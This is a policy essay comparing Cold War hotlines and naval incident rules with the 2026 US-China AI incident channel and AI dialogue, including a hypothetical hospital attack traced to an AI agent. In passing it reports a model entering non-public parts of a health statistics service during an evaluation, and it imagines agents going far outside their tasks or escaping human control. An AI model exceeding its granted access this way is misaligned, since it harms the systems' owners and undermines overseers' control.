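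The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was the first to use the link in a crisis, on 5 June 1967, the morning Israel attacked Egypt. The American end was in the Pentagon, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had it extended to the White House. The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, and American carrier aircraft flew towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. Soviet ships shadowing the American fleet could see whether the aircraft did what Johnson had said, which made this message easier to believe than most.

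Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast, and a ceasefire took hold that day. The link let each leader state his position quickly but did not soften either position. Nobody can say whether Moscow would have misread the flight of 8 June without Johnson's message, but that message is probably the best example of a hotline working as its designers intended.

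### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships met far more often than the two countries' leaders exchanged messages. In the 1960s the ships followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and pointed guns at each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, combined a communication channel with rules of conduct at sea. Ships watching each other had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews were not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, or to fire objects towards them. Commanders had to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. When an incident did occur, the navies exchanged information through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each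 other's capitals. Delegations from the two navies also met every year to review the past year's incidents.

Officers on both sides credited the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer, and the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Relations between the two countries were also improving in the early 1970s, so the agreement was not the only cause. But it probably helped, because both navies had ships and crews to lose, the same kinds of encounter kept recurring, and the sailors who reviewed them could usually agree on what counts as bad seamanship. An officer who gave a false account one year would also face much the same counterparts the next.

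The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build, and it could not prevent a collision that one side had ordered. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed but the United States insisted its ships had a right to pass through. The captains understood each other well, but their governments disagreed about the law, and clearer signals would not have resolved that disagreement.

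### The cyber links of 2013 and the message of 2016

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three communication links for cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had passed arms control notifications between the capitals since the 1980s, would relay questions and warnings about cyber incidents. These centers were already staffed around the clock and needed no new equipment. A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator to a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Technicians could therefore raise a problem first and pass it up to officials with political authority.

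On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration sent a warning about election interference through the risk reduction centres. Russian intelligence had stolen emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks had been publishing them. The message reached the right office, and Moscow replied but conceded nothing, and WikiLeaks continued to publish the emails.

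American officials reported no major cyberattack on voting systems on election day. The message may have contributed to that, but Obama had also warned Putin in person in September, and Russia may never have planned such an attack. The United States was using a channel designed for misunderstandings to accuse Russia of a deliberate operation. Washington said it knew who was responsible, and the Russian government knew what its own services had done. The channel could make the threat official and show that it came from the whole government, but any effect on Russian behaviour depended on what Moscow expected Washington to do next.

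### Lines that nobody answers

China and the United States have several channels. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists a 1998 maritime consultation agreement, a 2008 telephone link between the defence ministries, two 2014 memoranda on military notifications and safe encounters, a 2016 cybercrime hotline and a 2019 working group on crisis communication. It also lists a dialogue between the two joint staffs, started in 2017, that the governments later disbanded.

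On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. After the collision, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried for roughly half a day to reach senior Chinese officials before anyone would talk to him. One likely reason is that the officials who could have answered had no authority to say anything until the leadership had decided on a position, and the leadership was relying on the military's account of the collision.

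In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, then proposed a call between the two defence chiefs. China declined (Pacific Forum, 2023). This time the ministries had a dedicated telephone link, so the obstacle was political. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The refusal probably did little direct harm, because the balloon was already down and neither side was about to shoot at anything else. But later that year *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs* (USCC, 2023), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reported that China was still refusing to help reestablish crisis communications.

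These two failures have different remedies. If officials stay silent because they lack instructions, their government can authorise a duty officer in advance to acknowledge a message, repeat it back and say when an answer will come. If a government refuses calls to show anger, more staff will not help. China also has a strategic reason for reluctance. American ships and aircraft patrol close to its coast much more often than Chinese ones patrol off California. Chinese officials have argued that reliable safety arrangements encourage more of these patrols by making them less risky for the Americans, which would make some fear of an accident useful to China as a deterrent.

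The International Crisis Group (2022) found that existing US-China mechanisms had contributed to stability, and thought that in some cases the most promising step was to use them better. A government can announce a new hotline quickly, but it is harder to establish whether someone will answer it, and outsiders usually find out only in a crisis.

### The US-China AI incident channel of 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday, 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion. Beijing did not answer immediately, but by the end of the week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced an agreement.

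The White House announced a US-China channel for AI incidents in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the channel. The White House version is "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all AI. The Chinese State Council's version uses "AI incidents" instead, as does the matching text in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Both governments also announced a separate AI dialogue, with its next exchange due in November.

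The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese texts kept the old one. The difference is probably harmless as long as the new term means all AI. But if American officials later used it in its older sense, AI far beyond human ability, one side might think the agreement did not cover an accident with an ordinary commercial model.

The announced wording is also looser than the American proposal. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The published sentence omits that condition, which would have set at least a rough threshold, and the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it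 is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated report of the speech. He described the wider dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

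That would make the channel mainly a way for a government to admit to the victim that its country's AI has caused trouble abroad. The sentence from September is broad enough to let a victim ask questions too, but neither government has said it would have to answer them. The difference matters because the government of the country where the AI was running may be the last to learn of the trouble.

Set beside the Cold War arrangements, most parts of the new channel are still missing from public view.

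| Part | Washington-Moscow link (1963) | Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | US-China AI channel (agreed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may call | Heads of government | The navies, through attachés | Either government; no office named |
| What justifies a call | An undefined emergency | A collision or other incident at sea | A "serious" AI incident; no threshold published |
| Who answers | Operators on duty day and night | Naval staff | Unpublished |
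| How the receiver knows it is genuine | Matching code tapes | Attachés known to the other navy | Unpublished |
| What must happen next | Prompt delivery to the leader | Exchange of information and a yearly review | Unpublished |

The governments may have settled some of these points privately, and they have good reasons not to publish a telephone number or an authentication method. They have less reason to hide the definition of an incident, since companies and hospitals would need to know what to report, so they probably have not agreed on one. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

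If the threshold for using the channel is low, the channel will fill with minor faults, and the other side will learn something from each alert about how the sender's models fail. But a high threshold may leave officials arguing during the important hours about whether an event qualifies. One solution is to have two levels, so that technicians pass on small events routinely and only an event that has endangered lives or essential services goes to a senior official. The US-Russian links of 2013 were structured roughly this way.

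Godek and Elmgren propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which the parties would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The announced channel corresponds most closely to the notification procedures. Incident reviews may be the easiest part to neglect, although the yearly review allowed the American and Soviet navies to learn from their mistakes.

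Politics may limit the follow-up. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An administration with that view can accept a warning line fairly easily, because it doesn't restrict what either country builds. A duty to investigate an American company's model and give the findings to Beijing would be much harder to accept.

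The two militaries are working on a separate crisis-communications memorandum, which they mean to conclude "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry listed it apart from the AI channel, after its eight numbered results. In an Associated Press report republished by ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization said the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy alone could. Some events could belong to either channel, such as an AI-guided drone straying into a warship's path. Godek and Elmgren would send such cases to the existing defence channels, which seems sensible because the officers there already know how to discuss ships and aircraft.

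By early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the AI channel was working. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks but does not mention the channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports on an interview Bessent gave the next day, does not mention it either. Officials could have opened the channel quietly, but until one of them says so, it is safest to treat it as agreed but not yet operating.

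### A hospital example

Suppose that computers across a hospital network in Guangzhou begin to fail, forcing surgeons to postpone operations and ambulances to go elsewhere. Chinese investigators trace the commands to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, running on rented servers in Virginia. Officials in Beijing do not know whether American intelligence sent it, a criminal gang is using it to extort money, or it belongs to a company and has gone far outside its assigned task. Officials in Washington do not know either, because they have not noticed the incident. The same thing could happen with the countries reversed.

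The third explanation has become more plausible. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If a model did the same in a Chinese system, it could look much like espionage until the developer explained what had happened.

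When Beijing calls, even a short conversation can settle several practical matters. Beijing can give the server addresses and the time of the first failure, and ask for the agent to be shut down. Washington can confirm that it has the message, find the company that owns the servers, and ask it to cut off the customer. Washington can also ask whether other hospitals are affected, and tell Beijing if American hospitals have the same problem, which would make it less likely that this was an American attack. Each side can say what it is about to do. If Chinese technicians intend to probe the servers in Virginia, it would help to tell the Americans first. The useful statements are mostly ones the listener can check, as with Johnson's aircraft in 1967.

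The call cannot establish who was behind the agent. The best evidence is in the company's records, but these are in the country under suspicion, and a government that ran the operation could alter them. Even an honest search may not settle the matter, because the customer may have used a stolen identity, and a criminal may be working for a state. The agent may also have chosen a destructive way to carry out a legitimate instruction, so governments could disagree about whether anyone intended the harm. Answering these questions could take weeks, but Beijing may feel it has to respond within a day.

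Some invented numbers show how much the quality of the answer matters. Before calling, Beijing puts the chance of an American state operation at 30%, a criminal at 40% and a malfunction at 30%. If Washington simply says "it wasn't us", the estimate stays at 30%, because it would say that in every case. Now suppose that Washington quickly shuts down the agent and hands over detailed records. Beijing thinks this would happen 90% of the time after a malfunction, 60% of the time after a crime, and only 20% of the time after a state operation, since Washington would then have to sacrifice the operation or forge the records. The chance of a state operation falls to

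(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 11%.

If no such help comes, the same reasoning raises the chance of a state operation to about 56%. But if the channel is so badly staffed that half of the help Washington means to give never gets through, silence should raise the chance only to 38%, because the help may have been sent and lost. If Beijing believes the line is reliable, it will still put the chance at 56%, and it may retaliate because of a staffing failure. The hourly tests on the Washington-Moscow link were an easy way to guard against this mistake.

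Beijing may have decided not to call. A call would reveal that one of its hospital networks is down and easy to attack. Sharing the server addresses might show how Chinese investigators can trace traffic through American networks, which their intelligence service would rather keep secret. A call also commits officials to an awkward next step if the answer is unsatisfactory. A government that expects a denial may prefer to repair the network, keep quiet and prepare its own operation.

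Under the arrangement Bessent describes, Washington should send a warning if it discovers the problem first, but it has its own reasons to stay silent. The model might be secret, or the explanation might reveal a weakness that Chinese hackers could use against the same company's other customers. The company may have told the government nothing, fearing lawsuits and bad publicity. Officials may also hope that the agent will stop before anyone traces it, especially if the other government treats warnings as admissions of guilt. The channel therefore works best if both governments agree beforehand that a prompt warning is not a confession of hostile intent.

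States could also exploit that understanding by lying. A state that had attacked the hospital on purpose could report a malfunction, apologise and escape retaliation. The victim could invent or exaggerate an incident to obtain technical details of the other side's models. Neither lie is likely to work many times, because a state that repeatedly blames malfunctions for damage to its rival's hospitals will stop being believed. But a single successful lie might still be worthwhile in a serious crisis, when the other side most needs accurate reports.

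Beijing can use more than the government line. Its technicians could contact the company directly or use the UN's directory of national contact points for cyber incidents. An engineer in Virginia who can shut down the server is more useful to the patients in Guangzhou than a conversation between ministers. The government line is there to stop a second attack, in case someone in Beijing is already choosing an American target.

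## Talks between rival governments: shared practice or mutual promises

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced their AI incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI. Neither government has clearly said what the dialogue should produce. They could use it to compare how each handles the dangers of AI, or to make promises to each other.

In a parallel exchange, each side shares its practices and then decides for itself what to do, without trading concessions. For example, American and Chinese testers could describe how they test new AI models for the ability to break into computer networks, and each country would adopt whatever methods it found useful. In a reciprocal commitment, each side makes a promise that holds only if the other keeps its own. Each government might promise to block the release of any model that scored above an agreed level on such tests, for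 as long as the other did the same.

### When sharing is enough

Suppose a safety measure costs a state c and prevents harm worth b to that state and s to its rival. If b is greater than c, the state gains by taking the measure whatever its rival does. If b is less than c but b + s is greater than c, both states gain when both take the measure, but each would rather let the other pay for it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state that tests loses time worth 5 and prevents harm worth 3 at home and 4 abroad. If both states test, each gains 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. If only one tests, it loses 2 and its rival gains 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so the states need a reciprocal commitment and some way to notice cheating. Now suppose the talks convince each government that it had underestimated the danger to its own banks and hospitals, and that testing prevents harm worth 6 at home. Each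 will then test without any promise from the other, because the benefit at home exceeds the lost time.

A parallel exchange can therefore change a government's behavior when it has misjudged a risk to itself, but not when both governments understand the risk and each would rather leave the other to address it. People who disagree about the US-China dialogue often implicitly disagree about which kind of risk AI mostly poses.

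The two kinds of talks also need different people in the room.

| | Parallel exchange | Reciprocal commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must attend | People who test and secure AI systems, with an official senior enough to let them speak | Officials who can bind their government and its companies, with experts to advise them |
| Trust needed | Enough to show methods that the other side could misuse | Enough to expect the other side to keep its word when breaking it would pay |
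| Checking | Each side tries out the other's methods at home | Data, inspections or intelligence that expose cheating quickly |
| If one side leaves | The other keeps what it has learned | The other is free to drop its promise |

Shared practices and mutual promises differ most in how easily the other side can check them. If Chinese engineers describe a test that catches dangerous models, American engineers can run it on their own models and see whether it works, without having to trust the Chinese engineers. To check a promise to hold back dangerous models, the Americans would have to find out about models that a Chinese company had never released and tests it might have skipped. Sharing tests still takes some trust, though, because a good test of hacking ability is also a guide to improving it.

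### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, the American team consisted of technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation moved from the risks of AI to politics and trade.

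The two delegations came prepared to discuss different subjects. The Chinese diplomats could object to American chip controls but could hardly explain how a laboratory in Hangzhou tests a model, and the American testing experts had no authority over chip controls. The two governments held no second round of talks while Biden was in office.

MacCarthy and Schonander fear a repeat of the Geneva meeting because of rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body. They want Washington to send someone of equal rank, along with experts. But Beijing may have chosen its Geneva delegation because it wanted to discuss chip controls. In that case, better-matched delegations would not have made the meeting succeed.

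On 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office, Biden met Xi in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", an idea that experts from the two countries had already discussed unofficially. MacCarthy and Schonander cite this as a model of what a parallel exchange can produce. Each leader thought human control was a good idea for his own country, and neither made his restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

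American nuclear policy supports this reading, since it already included a similar rule in 2022. Any leader also has his own reason to follow the rule, because it keeps him in charge of his arsenal.

The statement covers the decision to launch, but it does not mention AI in the radar and satellite networks that would warn a president of an attack. If such a network reports an attack that isn't happening and the president has ten minutes to respond, a human still decides, but relies on the machine's evidence. Outsiders also cannot check compliance, because they cannot see inside either country's command system. This is a small weakness while both sides want to keep the promise anyway, but it would be a large one if either were tempted to break it.

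### Mythos and the Beijing summit of May 2026

An announcement by the American developer Anthropic prompted the push for new talks. On 7 April 2026 the company said that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It shared Mythos with selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, according to Brookings, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

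Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes Beijing's reaction to the model in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Beijing was officially sceptical at first, treating the model as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later it worried that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. Beijing had raised its estimate of the harm AI could do to China before any delegation met.

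Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) summarises the White House fact sheet and the Chinese foreign minister's briefing, and neither summary mentions AI. In *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), a collection from the Washington think tank CSIS, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi saw little progress on AI or cyber operations. The agreement to hold talks on AI emerged from officials' remarks. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

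Bessent had picked the easiest part of the subject to discuss. Both governments want to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and they can talk about that without admitting what they might do with such models themselves.

Some former American officials also welcomed the talks, arguing that they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may help win support for the dialogue in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too. A delegation that thinks its counterparts have come to collect intelligence will hold back its most useful information.

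### New York, September 2026

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on Sunday 20 September for economic talks, and that the two teams also discussed AI. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesperson called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

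This time the delegations did match, but both sides named economic officials. Their experience in trading tariff cuts for soybean purchases prepares them to strike a reciprocal bargain, but not to compare ways of testing a model. The location may have been chosen mostly for convenience, because Bessent and He already had a working relationship and a scheduled meeting.

By the end of Xi's visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a separate dialogue on AI. Its purpose was to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), with the next round in November. The American version, as Berkowitz reports it, also covers risks and benefits and includes a promise to meet by November. Both versions describe a parallel exchange and commit the governments only to meeting.

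Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He welcomed the talks with Washington but described the United Nations as the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So neither government was presenting the dialogue as a place to make rules.

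Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, hoped for more. Citing people connected with the Chinese negotiating team, it wrote that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. Its article, republished by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (the title asks what the November talks will cover), proposed that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if one of them failed to report. Agreeing on consequences would turn the exchange into a reciprocal commitment. The proposals are the account's own and shouldn't be taken as Beijing's position.

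### Did the November round take place?

Bessent expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in November and to discuss dangers such as AI agents that escape human control, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報). On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting of the AI dialogue would be and whether high-ranking officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, as reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. EconoTimes notes that the governments had still not announced a date by 17 November.

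Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, the Chinese magazine Caixin's website published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri on what the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next. A caption there still listed the next round for November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place.

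The public record does not show that the November round of expert talks took place. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it did not, but it carries some weight because the same governments announced other meetings. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that China's commerce ministry disclosed a video conference of the Board of Trade within six days. Officials may have met quietly on AI, or they may count the leaders' own conversation as the round. Bessent's earlier statement that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue fits either possibility.

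The missed date meant that by December there was no public evidence of the regular contact between specialists that MacCarthy and Schonander consider essential. The dialogue was only in its first two months, however, so this does not mean that it has failed. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, but it is unknown whether anyone has done this yet.

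### Bessent's account of a military understanding

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne quotes several of his descriptions, which differ. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

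A ship's air-defence system may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, without human approval. That would break a rule covering any military decision, but probably not one covering only major operations. A swarm of drones that picks its own targets after a general has ordered the attack would also satisfy the second rule, since a human launched the operation. "Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" of 2024, because it covers an officer who approves two hundred targets an hour on a computer's recommendation.

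The 2026 understanding so far rests on one American official's television interview, and no Chinese text appears to confirm any version of it. Xi's call in Shenzhen for more communication on AI safety risks was much vaguer. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear sentence.

Xi may well have agreed to something of the kind. In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, though they defined such weapons so narrowly that few real ones would have qualified. Governments can agree in general terms without giving up much. But the comparison with nuclear weapons can mislead, because the wider rule would be harder to keep. A government gains little by letting a machine decide on nuclear war, whereas faster machine decisions may win an air battle. If the new understanding restricts anything the two armed forces want to do, it is a promise that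 needs checking, and Bessent described no way to check it.

### What the dialogue should aim for

MacCarthy and Schonander want to limit the talks to technical practice, starting with a short list of dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could damage essential services. Government experts from both countries would meet often to compare tests, including red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They would also compare ways to make models do what users intend and to keep them inside secure environments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel". Each country would adopt safety measures without requiring the other to do the same or concede something in return.

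Their main reason is that Washington and Beijing do not trust each other enough for anything else. Red lines might come later, after the two governments have gradually built confidence. They also propose keeping the talks away from subjects that one side could use to hold the other back. Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, and Beijing would see American pressure against this as an attempt to weaken Chinese companies, using safety as a pretext. EconoTimes quotes a similar view from Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, who would begin by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

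But a parallel exchange can only get each country to do what it would do anyway once it was well informed. Open models are a hard case because people who download one can modify it and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge, and the resulting harm may occur anywhere in the world. In the terms of the small model above, much of the benefit of caution then goes to other countries, so Chinese testers might learn exactly how dangerous an open model was and still see no national reason to withhold it. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to work on making open models safer, which may help, but they rule out using the talks to restrict those models.

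Supporters of shared practice can fairly answer that tests of AI systems are still so imprecise that each government could misjudge some of the dangers it faces. This argument is strongest in the early years of the dialogue, when there is still much to learn.

Their position on norms is less consistent. They say the two governments should not aim even for shared norms, but they recommend the 2024 nuclear statement as a model, and that statement is a shared norm. Perhaps they mean that governments should not set out to write norms but may announce one if they find they already agree.

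Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, wants the dialogue to prepare for crises. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism", in which the governments would define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biological dangers, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models, and use by third parties. Triolo argues in DigiChina that export bans no longer force the other side to back down, because each control invites retaliation and damages companies and allies. He sees Mythos as a reason for guardrails and shared defence instead of more bans.

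Rival governments have a good practical reason to agree on red lines in advance. After a serious attack, each government will have to decide within hours whether the other has done something intolerable, and it will decide badly if the two have never discussed what is intolerable. An incident channel lets them communicate during the crisis but doesn't give them a shared standard for judging the attack.

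But the American and Chinese governments both break into foreign networks in secret. It is hard to write a red line against operations that neither admits to, and harder to enforce one when finding the culprit takes weeks. Either government may also take a published line as permission for everything just short of it. MacCarthy and Schonander think the plan is more than the next phase can achieve. They may be too pessimistic about the last item on Triolo's list, use by criminals and terrorists, which Bessent already wanted to discuss in May. Model theft would be the hardest to agree on, because one side would mostly be accusing the other.

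Triolo's idea of shared defence has also become harder to carry out. In May he suggested that Washington consider letting China use powerful American models for defensive purposes. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its strongest models. It later lifted the controls on one of them but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. By July, Triolo was calling Chinese access "politically radioactive".

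Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has the most ambitious aim. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest constraints on American capabilities. He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and would exclude those controls from the safety talks.

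Limits on development are meant for dangers that exchanging practices cannot address, those that both sides understand but neither will make sacrifices alone to prevent. Limits might be the only remedy if a sufficiently advanced model would be dangerous even inside the laboratory that built it. A country with a comfortable lead can also slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

Beijing would have little reason to accept limits from a government that was also trying to keep it as far behind as possible, especially since those limits might fix China in second place. Washington's most obvious offer in return is access to chips, which McGuire and the Brookings paper both recommend keeping out of the dialogue. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so Chinese officials will probably write safety rules while speeding up deployment. And since Trump has resisted guardrails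 at home, it is doubtful that the United States would carry out even its modest half of the bargain.

For the next year or two, technical exchange seems the most realistic of these aims, and its failure would do the least harm. The governments could add an agreed definition of a serious incident early on. But if AI proves as dangerous as McGuire's position assumes, technical exchange would not be enough, because comparing notes may not change the riskiest decisions. The two governments have tried a real promise about technology once before, and its record gives some idea of what a more ambitious agreement might achieve.

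### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama pledged that neither government would hack into networks to steal business secrets, or "knowingly support" such theft, with the "intent" of giving companies or industries an edge over their competitors. They also set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with investigations.

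The commitment was narrow and did not cover ordinary spying, including the theft, disclosed that June, of records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. American officials blamed China for that theft but tended to treat it as normal intelligence work. The words "knowingly" and "intent" also left room for denial. A government could say it knew nothing of a contractor's activities, or that it had stolen an engine design for its air force and not for a manufacturer.

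Both governments made the same promise, but it required much more of China. The United States maintained that it already did not steal secrets on behalf of its companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing. It therefore could not threaten to resume such theft if China cheated, as a player in the repeated game would, and needed a different threat.

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking five companies and a trade union. Beijing responded by suspending a bilateral working group on cyber issues, though American pressure later helped to open another forum. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profited from cyber theft. In late August, a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing such sanctions against Chinese firms. Meng Jianzhu, the Communist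 Party's security chief, flew in during September for several days of negotiation, and the two sides agreed on a text in time for Xi's visit.

The early results looked like a success. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 72 hacking groups that it believed to be based in China or working for Chinese state interests. FireEye had observed 262 network break-ins by these groups, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The number of break-ins active in a given month fell from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

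FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke, and treated their agreement as one event in a longer change rather than its main cause. The theft also continued. FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported attempts against seven technology and drug companies in the first weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

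Later American findings were worse. In March 2018 the US trade representative concluded that China was still using cyber theft to help its industries. That November Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. In December prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security in a hacking campaign that allegedly ran from 2006 to 2018. China rejected the accusations. The US government was by then fighting a trade war with China and had a reason to publicise these findings, but private security companies had been tracking the same hackers independently.

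If the prosecutors were right about the dates, some of this theft never paused. Perhaps some hackers stopped, others carried on, and the second group later grew. Commentators often say instead that the promise held for a year or two and then collapsed.

### Why the figures cannot settle what worked

The fall that FireEye recorded could have come from the talks, from American criminal charges and the threat of sanctions, or from a reorganisation of the Chinese military. Xi was planning the reorganisation by 2014, and at the end of 2015 it brought the army's scattered cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. His campaign against corruption may also have helped, by making it riskier for officers to hack companies on the side for private profit.

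The promise made in September 2015 cannot have started the decline, which began in 2014, but it could still have affected the later part of the decline or how long the low level lasted. The charges of May 2014 fit the start of the decline fairly well, but so does the preparation of the military reform.

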